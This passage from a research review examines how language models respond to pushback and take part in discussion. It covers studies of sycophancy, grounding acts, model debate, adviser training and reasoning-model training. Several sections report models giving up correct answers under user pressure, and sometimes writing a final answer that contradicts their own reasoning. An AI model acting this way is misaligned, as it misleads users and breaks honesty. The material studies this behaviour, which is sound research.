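With reasoning on, the pushback changed the model's answer but not its written conclusion in about half of these cases on the first two sets. It is as if Ruth worked out on paper that the answer was A and 7, then told Tom "A and 4" because he had asked whether she was sure. The model may have learned that people often revise an answer after such a question, but the study doesn't test this.

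Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates the mismatch, but the rates in the table suggest a smaller effect. In about 6% of cases with reasoning on ($0.120 \times 0.507$) and 4% with it off, the model gave up a right answer on the general-knowledge questions even though its trace still supported that answer. Cases in which it gave up a right answer that the trace no longer supported fell from about 26% to 6% with reasoning on. Reasoning mainly made the model less likely to give up right answers under pressure, and mismatches make up a larger share of the remaining failures.

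The researchers also looked at each option's probability just before the model wrote its answer. In 84% of the mismatched cases, the right option was still the most probable, but the model's full reply gave a different one. Many of these errors followed challenges that named a wrong option, so the researchers suspect that the user's suggestion influences the model late in the process.

Making the model rewrite its answer to match its trace did more harm than good. On the general-knowledge questions, 56% of the rewrites did harm and 13% corrected an error. The traces often also mentioned the user's suggestion, and the model sometimes adopted that instead.

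GPT-4o, acting as a second judge, found the same conclusion in 86 of 100 mismatched traces and found 13 others unclear. But nearly all the strong evidence comes from Qwen3-32B. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar pattern on the harder questions, but it gave up a right answer only 17 times.

### When it makes sense to give in

Changing an answer because someone disagrees can be reasonable, since an experienced partner's opinion is itself evidence. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that models give in to users because they treat what they read as evidence and give a user's unsupported claim too much weight.

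In one experiment, two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 answered multiple-choice questions accompanied by a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. The models adopted that answer more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. The higher the source's stated record of accuracy, the more often they adopted it. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer switched to the source's more often than to the user's.

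The models behaved much the same whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer, so they don't seem to agree in order to please the user. They could still have learned the habit from training that rewarded agreement, since a habit can persist even when the user won't see the answer.

A model that resists the user may also be stubborn. In a test where half the suggestions were right, Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and only 27% of those from credible sources. Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Prompts that made models less willing to follow users also made them less willing to follow better sources. In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues zeroed out 1,000 parameters that supported giving in to users, and the models also became less responsive to experts, reference works and tool results. A low rate of giving in therefore does not show that a model responds to reasons.

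Other results are more mixed. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that process images as well as text. A bare statement of a wrong answer swayed them 58% of the time on average, compared with 45% for an appeal to authority and 40% for an appeal to what others think. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that models gave in more often when their first answer was wrong, and that writing out their reasoning protected right answers more than wrong ones. We would hope for both patterns in a reasoner, but the models still abandoned some right answers.

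*BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) separated evidence from pressure more directly. Guo and Cui wrote 36 scenarios, each in four versions, with or without a relevant new fact and with or without someone pressing for the conclusion the fact supports. They scored from −1 to 1 how far each addition moved the model towards that conclusion.

Qwen3-8B responded more to evidence than to pressure when it had to say whether it supported a claim (0.35 against 0.12), but more to pressure when it had to recommend an action (0.18 against −0.04 for evidence). Llama-3.1-8B also responded more to evidence in its judgments, but neither evidence nor pressure had a clear effect on its recommendations. These are small models with reasoning switched off, but the results are a reason not to rely on one type of question. In the card discussion, a model might correctly say that the 4 is irrelevant and still recommend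 turning it over because Tom wants to.

A relevant fact or a reliable source gives someone grounds for changing their mind, even without an argument. Ines's counterexample lets Ruth see for herself why the 4 doesn't matter, so she doesn't have to trust Ines. To test whether models respond to the reasons in an argument rather than to who gives it, we need to compare arguments of different quality from the same speaker.

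### Reasoning as a tool for argument

According to the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with others. In their argumentative theory, people are lazy when they produce reasons for their own views but demanding when they judge other people's. This makes individuals biased, but it can work well in a group, because each person argues for one view and the others look for its faults. Supporters often cite the card task, which groups solve far more often than individuals do.

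In a master's dissertation, *Social Reasoning in Machines*, Pecher (2026) tested whether debates between language models work in the same way. Four models with 3 to 675 billion parameters answered 100 questions about common misconceptions. Each then criticized the others' answers and revised its own, for four rounds. The models' scores moved closer together and improved overall.

The general improvement disappeared when the models received irrelevant remarks as criticism or revised their answers alone. Groups of four copies of the same model didn't improve either, whether the model was small, medium or large. Pecher takes this as support for the theory, which says a group needs members with different views.

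But weaker models could also improve by adopting the answers of stronger ones, without judging any arguments. Deference would explain all these results too, because irrelevant remarks contain no answers to adopt, a model working alone has no other answers to copy, and four copies of one model have little to learn from each other. Showing models one another's answers without the reasons could separate the two explanations, but Pecher didn't test this.

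Pecher also checked by hand, for ten of the questions, whether the criticism supported the right answer. Of the criticisms that came before a right answer, 70% did, compared with 23% of those that came before a wrong one. Pecher thought the link between good criticism and right answers mostly vanished after adjusting for how common right answers were, but the gap is still large. Question difficulty is a more serious problem, because both the critics and the model they criticize are likely to be right on an easy question, so the link can arise without any persuasion.

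In another experiment, eight fixed critics challenged one model at a time. The 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 rose from 51% to 78% correct in three rounds, while the 27-billion-parameter version rose only from 72% to 74%. Pecher concludes that the small model is better at correcting itself, but a model that simply accepted what most of its critics said could improve in the same way.

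## Whether next-token training or later training is responsible

Nearly all the models that gave in to pushback or failed to pool their information were assistants, so later training may have caused these behaviors. Researchers can test this by comparing differently trained versions of the same model.

### Grounding acts in people and models

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison, used 100 human conversations from each of three settings: emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity donations. Whenever it was the supporter's, teacher's or persuader's turn, GPT-3.5 was given the conversation so far and a short instruction, such as to play a therapist, and wrote the next message. The model always continued from what the people had actually said, so its mistakes couldn't build up from one turn to the next.

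GPT-4 then identified three kinds of grounding act: follow-up questions, clarifying questions, and messages that only acknowledge, such as "I see". In one lesson, a student described being the leader of the class, like a president or mayor. The teacher asked whether that was like a head girl. GPT-3.5 instead remarked that leading a class is a big responsibility.

The table gives the percentage of messages that contained each act, for people and then for GPT-3.5.

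| Setting | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgments | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9 / 10.8 | 12.9 / 1.1 | 3.1 / 0.0 |
| English lessons | 12.0 / 11.6 | 16.6 / 5.7 | 3.8 / 0.6 |
| Charity appeals | 8.2 / 1.7 | 6.1 / 1.8 | 0.3 / 0.0 |

The study reports that the model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely to contain a grounding act, though averaging the nine reductions in the table gives about 73%. The gap varies, since GPT-3.5 asked almost as many follow-up questions as the teachers did.

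A model that asked a question in every message would score high on frequency but irritate people, so the researchers also used Cohen's kappa to measure whether the model's grounding acts came at the same points as people's. In emotional support, kappa was 0.12 for follow-up questions, 0.03 for acknowledgments and 0 for clarifying questions. Between two people it was 0.30 to 0.48, so people also disagree about when to ask.

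GPT-3.5 imitated the supporters badly. A good predictor of these transcripts would produce acknowledgments about as often as they did. Later training is the obvious explanation, but next-token training could also be responsible, because only a small part of a training corpus is emotional support, and much of the rest is text in which a writer answers a question at length without asking anything back.

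### What preference training changes

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues separated the stages by training an open model, Mistral 7B, first with instruction tuning and then with DPO, a form of preference optimization. They saved ten versions during each stage and repeated the emotional-support test on all of them.

Agreement with people showed no trend during instruction tuning, but it fell steadily during preference training for all three acts (correlations between training steps and agreement ranged from −0.70 to −0.89). The next table compares the two resulting models.

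| Act | People, rate | After instruction tuning, rate (kappa) | After preference training, rate (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | 27.9% | 20.0% (0.18) | 16.0% (0.15) |
| Acknowledgments | 12.9% | 12.1% (0.27) | 19.1% (0.19) |
| Clarifying questions | 3.1% | 0.5% (0.12) | 0.9% (0.10) |

In Mistral, only follow-up questions became rarer after preference training, although the study's summary is that preference training reduces grounding acts. The rates of the three grounding acts add up to 32.6% before preference training and 36.0% after it. Their timing got worse, but the individual kappas used to measure it have wide margins of error.

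The researchers also tested 7-billion-parameter Llama models that others had trained on human preferences. Grounding acts did become less frequent in those models, by 7% on average with one training method and 12% with DPO. Agreement with people fell much further, by 39% and 43%. So preference training seems to affect when a model uses grounding acts more than how often it uses them.

The preference data may explain this. Among the preferred responses used to train Mistral, 13.8% contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. Raters for these datasets usually judge one reply at a time. If Tom asks "The 4? Why?", the benefit comes two turns later, when Ines can challenge Ruth's reason. A rater who saw only Tom's message might well prefer one that explained the whole puzzle.

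This is fairly good evidence that preference training makes one part of participation worse. It is weaker evidence about the effect of next-token training, because the main comparison starts from models that were already instruction-tuned. An untuned Mistral could continue the transcripts, and its rates would show how much of the gap existed before any tuning.

### Assistants in use, and attempts to fix them

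In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) looked for the same gap in logs of people using ChatGPT and Bing Chat. They report that the models were a third as likely as people to clarify something and a sixteenth as likely to ask a follow-up question.

These ratios compare assistants with their own users. The study also includes booking conversations in which a person played the assistant, and those human assistants clarified in 2% of their turns, the same rate as the models. But the conversations with models needed more clarification. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with a model, compared with 3% with a human assistant. Models also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. Models and human assistants differ more clearly in follow-up questions, where users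 asked only 1.7 times as many as human assistants did.

Misunderstandings also tended to persist. In the ChatGPT logs, the probability that a user's message was an attempt to repair one was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% right after another attempt.

The researchers then built a test from about 1,700 opening messages. They trained a small model to predict, from the opening message alone, whether the user would later have to correct the assistant, clarify something or ask for more. To pass, an assistant had to ask an appropriate question if the model predicted any of these, and answer directly if it didn't. Seven assistants from 2024 and early 2025 passed 23% of the time on average. They passed 96% of the time when no question was needed and 2% when one was.

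Some of the test's criteria are debatable. For example, the reply counted as correct for "What causes tailbone pain?" is a question, though many people would simply answer. The forecasts were also only moderately accurate, scoring 0.61, where 0.5 is chance.

Telling a model to ask questions helps. When the forecaster decided whether to add such an instruction, Llama 3.1 8B passed 54% of the time. But forecasters trained in the same way had also selected the test messages, so this result is evidence that the model can ask when told to, and much weaker evidence that anyone can tell when it should. In the 2023 study, an instruction to ask more raised GPT-3.5's rate of follow-up questions from 11% to 42%, well above the human rate. The timing of its follow-up questions also agreed more with people's, rising from 0.12 to 0.26, but agreement on clarifying questions didn't improve.

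So the assistants had an ability they rarely used by default. Later training could have suppressed it, but Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues cite work by Hewitt and colleagues (2024) suggesting that base models already lean towards following instructions, probably because their training text contains so many examples of it. If so, next-token training is responsible for part of the failure.

More grounding acts wouldn't necessarily mean more shared understanding either. *Is That Clear?* (2026) points out that people who have answered a clarifying question may feel understood and check the next answer less carefully, even if it is wrong.

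### Training a model to make a group reconsider

Other kinds of later training aim to improve collaboration. Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to advise groups working on the card task or the task with the balance scale and coloured blocks. The adviser should notice when members hold conflicting beliefs and prompt them to reconsider, without giving the answer.

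GPT-4o wrote the training data by playing both the adviser and the group. At each turn it proposed several remarks, wrote the group's reaction to each, and scored each remark from 1 to 10 for how much it helped. The highest- and lowest-scoring remarks became a training pair. For the card task, the researchers expanded 6,000 pairs into about 69,000 by swapping letters and numbers for others of the same kind.

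They were concerned that a group may not take advice as the adviser meant it. Let $s$ be the conversation so far, $a'$ the adviser's remark and $a$ what the group makes of it. Then

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_{a'} \pi_{\text{adviser}}(a' \mid s)\; \pi_{\text{group}}(a \mid s, a')$$

Suppose the adviser always makes the sound suggestion to look at the 7, and the group turns this into the right answer, "A and 7", 60% of the time and into "A, 4 and 7" the other 40%. Standard preference methods optimize the suggestion as if the group would adopt it unchanged. The researchers' preferred method, FAAF, also trains the adviser on descriptions of the disagreement it is meant to resolve.

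In the test, copies of GPT-4o-mini played the group members, either normally or under instructions to acknowledge the advice without acting on it in their next move. The table shows how often they chose the right cards. For the block task, it shows what share of the claims they agreed on were false when they behaved normally.

| Adviser's training | Right cards, normal group | Right cards, group told not to act on advice | False claims about blocks, normal group |
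|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning on good remarks | 35.5% | 28.3% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of whole successful dialogues | 36.9% | 47.4% | 9.4% |
| PPO, a reinforcement learning method | 40.9% | 38.2% | 7.0% |
| IPO, a preference method | 35.2% | 39.1% | 14.0% |
| DPO, a preference method | 41.8% | 42.8% | 16.6% |
| FAAF | 48.5% | 52.6% | 7.1% |

Groups advised by the DPO version agreed on slightly more about the cards than those advised by the FAAF version, but chose correctly less often. In the block task, the DPO groups also agreed on slightly more claims, but the share of those claims that were false was more than twice as high. This supports the suspicion that ordinary preference training can favour agreement over correctness.

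It is less clear that the advice caused the differences. With four of the six methods, groups did better on the cards when told not to act on the adviser's suggestions. Those groups could still have taken up the advice later, but a comparison with groups that had no adviser would be easier to interpret. No people took part, and GPT-4o judged what the groups had agreed on.

All six advisers started from the same assistant, so the comparison is well suited to isolating the effect of the last step of training, but it can't show what the assistant had already learned from prediction. It also shows that "later training" isn't always distinct from next-token training, because supervised tuning and imitation use the same objective on text that someone has selected. An improvement from either method would still come from prediction, even though it came after pre-training.

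### Reasoning that reads like a discussion

Rewarding a model for right answers has quite different effects from rewarding it for replies that raters like. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, argue that it leads models to reason in a way that resembles a group discussion. They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models and four ordinary assistants. Gemini 2.5 Pro then read the reasoning and counted four conversational behaviours:

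- asking a question and then answering it
- shifting to a different approach or point of view
- setting one view against another
- reconciling conflicting views

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary assistant, come from the same base model. On the same problems, after adjusting for length, the share of traces containing more than one question and answer was 34.5 percentage points higher for R1 than for V3. The difference was 21.3 points for shifts of view and 19.1 for reconciliation. On a chemistry problem, R1's trace included objections to earlier steps and attempts at other ideas, while V3's went straight to a wrong answer. These behaviors were also more common in R1's traces on harder problems.

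The two models share a base, so the difference must come from later training. R1's training may have added these behaviours, or V3's may have removed them, since preference training seems to make questions less frequent. Counting these behaviours in the base model's output would help show which happened.

Kim and colleagues also had Gemini identify separate voices in the reasoning, each with its own personality and expertise. As a check, they gave it 1,196 transcripts of human debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers closely followed the real numbers, and in debates with two speakers it assigned 82% of the words to the right speaker. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the check doesn't show how many voices Gemini would find in a text by one person who is thinking hard and changing their mind.

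To test whether the conversational style contributes to the right answers, the researchers changed activations inside a smaller model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama derived from R1. They used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature that responds to expressions of surprise or realization, such as "Oh!", about two-thirds of the time in conversational text. As the model wrote, they added a multiple of the feature's direction $d$ to the activations $h_t$ at each token:

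$$h'_t = h_t + s \cdot d$$

The task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy on 1,024 problems rose from 27.1% to 54.8% with $s = 10$ and fell to 23.8% with $s = -10$. All four conversational behaviours rose and fell with accuracy.

The change in accuracy is strong evidence that the feature matters, but weaker evidence that conversation does, because steering the feature also made the model check its results far more often. In one example, the steered model kept writing "wait" and trying new combinations until one worked, whereas the original model gave up early with a wrong equation. Persistence could explain much of the gain. Amplifying randomly chosen conversational features raised accuracy by only 4.2 points more than amplifying random features of other kinds.

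### Rewarding only the right answer

The training experiment bears more directly on the question of stages, because it starts from a base model, Qwen-2.5-3B. Kim and colleagues trained it on Countdown with reinforcement learning for 250 steps. The reward was

$$R = 0.9 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.1 \times \text{format}$$

where each term is 1 if the answer is right, or properly formatted, and 0 otherwise. Nothing in the reward favours conversation.

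Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. The model also began to write questions to itself, and later to shift between approaches and contrast them. At step 40 it worked through combinations mechanically. By step 120 it wrote things like "Again no luck" and suggested that "we" try negative numbers. Shifts of approach became rarer after about step 160, as the model needed fewer. It hardly ever reconciled conflicting views, but there is little need for this in Countdown because an equation either hits the target or doesn't.

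In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of the base model by next-token prediction before the reinforcement learning. They trained one copy on 500 dialogues in which two to four characters solve a Countdown problem together, and the other on single-voice solutions to the same problems. The same larger Qwen assistant wrote both sets.

After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the dialogue-tuned Qwen model solved about 38% of problems and the monologue-tuned one 28%. The Qwen model with neither kind of tuning learned more slowly, but all three eventually reached almost the same accuracy. With Llama-3.2-3B, the gap widened instead. The dialogue-tuned model solved 11% of problems at step 70 and 40% at step 150, while the monologue-tuned one went from 5% to about 18%. The paper is inconsistent about what happened next. According to one caption, both the Qwen and Llama pairs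 converged, but according to the main text, the monologue-tuned Llama model levelled off.

Dialogue clearly helped at first, but it's uncertain why. In the published examples, the characters try a combination that fails, notice this and start again, while the monologue goes directly to the answer. The dialogues therefore also teach a model to recover from mistakes. A fairer control would be a monologue with the same false starts and corrections.

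Dialogue tuning on Countdown also sped up later learning on an unrelated task, telling true political headlines from false ones. Here the comparison was with an untuned model, so tuning on step-by-step solutions in a single voice might have helped just as much.

### Drawn out by reward or built by it

One explanation of these results is that next-token training had already stored a usable form of dialogue, and the reward drew it out. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model sometimes produces. Suppose that a base model questions itself in 2% of its attempts, that those attempts succeed 30% of the time, and that the others succeed 10% of the time. If each round of training made the model imitate only its successful attempts, the share $p$ of self-questioning attempts would change according to

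$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{0.30}{0.10}$$

After five rounds, $p$ would be 83%, but if it had started at zero, it would still be zero. A rare habit can therefore become common without anyone teaching it, but only if next-token training has already produced it.

The other explanation is that reinforcement learning produced the reasoning, while the style came from next-token training. In practice, reinforcement learning changes parameters that many behaviours share, so it can combine habits that the base model never combined. The model may have learned from the reward to check arithmetic and abandon failed attempts, and then used "wait" and "we" because those words accompany second thoughts in its training text. Mathematicians write "we" even when they work alone.

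The Qwen results somewhat favour this second explanation, or at least limit how much the first can explain. If good reasoning required a store of dialogue, the monologue-tuned model should have continued to perform worse. The Llama results favour the first explanation. Both models are small, and nobody has reported enough repeated runs to say which pattern is typical.

Two tests would better separate the explanations. Researchers could check whether the base model's rare attempts at self-questioning already succeed more often than its other attempts before reinforcement learning, as the first explanation requires. They could also penalize conversational wording during reinforcement learning, and if accuracy rose just as fast, the wording would be mostly style.

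*Introspective Experience from Conversational Environments as a Path to Better Learning* (Musat, Tolins and colleagues, 2026) defends a stronger version of the first explanation. It draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought that children's abilities appear first between people and only later within the child, to argue that good private reasoning is internalized discussion. The paper proposes testing this by training some models on solitary reasoning and others on disputes between several agents, then comparing them on unfamiliar kinds of tasks. If the models trained on solitary reasoning generalize as well as the others, the hypothesis is wrong. The Qwen models ended up performing equally well, but this doesn't quite refute the hypothesis because they were tested on the task they had trained on.

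### A discussion without a partner

Even if prediction did store a usable form of dialogue, a model that argues with itself is in a very different position from Ruth. All its voices draw on the same text, so none has information the others lack, such as news of a truck or a fire, and the model doesn't have to work out what to ask or mention. A misunderstanding between voices can't go unnoticed for three turns, and the model doesn't have to decide how far to trust a stranger.

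This may be why skill at reasoning alone carries over so poorly to groups, as happened with versions of GPT-5 in the hidden-profile tasks. In the test by Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, the reasoning model o3-mini passed 25.3% of the time, the same as GPT-4o. It was trained to reason at length before answering, and it began doing so without first checking what the user meant.

Rewarding right answers on solo problems doesn't teach a model to reason with someone else. On Countdown, the prompt contains everything the model needs, and asking the user a question would earn no reward. Kim and colleagues' results are therefore about how a single reasoner can use the form of a discussion, and they don't show that the same training makes a model good at taking part in a discussion with others.

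### What a clean comparison needs

We can confidently credit some abilities to next-token training because researchers found them in models with no later training. During pre-training, Pythia developed attention heads that handle beliefs and became more sensitive to entailment. There is no comparable evidence for the ability to take part in a discussion. The studies of grounding acts and advisers start from models already trained as assistants, and R1 and V3 share a base model but differ in all their later training.

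A clean test would train copies of one base model, or of one untrained network, on next-token prediction using two datasets that differ only in whether they contain dialogue. Matching the datasets is difficult, but researchers could rewrite each discussion as an account by a single author, with the same claims, reasons, mistakes and corrections in the same order and at about the same length. A third dataset could keep the dialogues but swap turns between conversations on the same topic, which would preserve how people talk but break the links between reasons and the objections to them. If a model trained on these scrambled dialogues did as well as one trained on the originals, it would have needed only surface patterns.

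The closest existing study, *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues, 2025), is very small in scale. It trained a network with 135 million parameters from scratch on 10 million words of conversation between children and their caregivers. The network then had to choose between a child's real reply and a random child utterance of the same length. The study excluded pairs in which the real reply repeated the adult's words, so the network couldn't find the answer just by matching words.

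The dialogue model chose the fitting reply about 64% of the time and a comparison model about 58%, where chance is 50%. On a standard grammar test, the dialogue model scored 56% and the comparison model 72%. Training only on dialogue may have helped with dialogue and hurt elsewhere, but the comparison model had also learned from a wider range of text and had preference training, either of which could have contributed to these differences. Choosing a fitting reply also takes much less inference than following an argument. For example, a child's "all gone" fits after "where's the kitty?" without anyone inferring anything.

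Preference training affected Padovani and colleagues' model differently from Mistral. Training it to prefer children's real replies to random ones raised its score to 68%. When replies written by a larger language model replaced the real ones, the score rose by only about half a point. Reinforcement learning with four automatic scores brought no improvement. Whether preference training damages or improves dialogue therefore depends on what the preferences reward. Similarly, reinforcement learning on theory-of-mind questions generalized better when the data offered no shortcuts.

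Researchers should test the models before any later training, using the probabilities they assign to possible next turns. They should then give all the models the same later training and test them again. The reason for the second test is that the stages may depend on each other. Suppose the share of discussions in which a model contributes a valid objection came out like this:

| Data for next-token training | Before later training | After later training |
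|---|---|---|
| Without dialogue | 20% | 50% |
| With dialogue | 20% | 70% |

In this invented example, training on dialogue adds 20 points, but only after later training. Judging by the first test alone, dialogue would seem to have taught the model nothing. If researchers only compared the same model before and after later training, the whole gain would seem to come from the later stage. Kim and colleagues' early Countdown results follow roughly this pattern, since training on dialogue helped the model learn faster from reward afterward. If joint reasoning works the same way, the question of which stage is responsible has no single answer, and researchers would have to report how much each contributes with and without the other.
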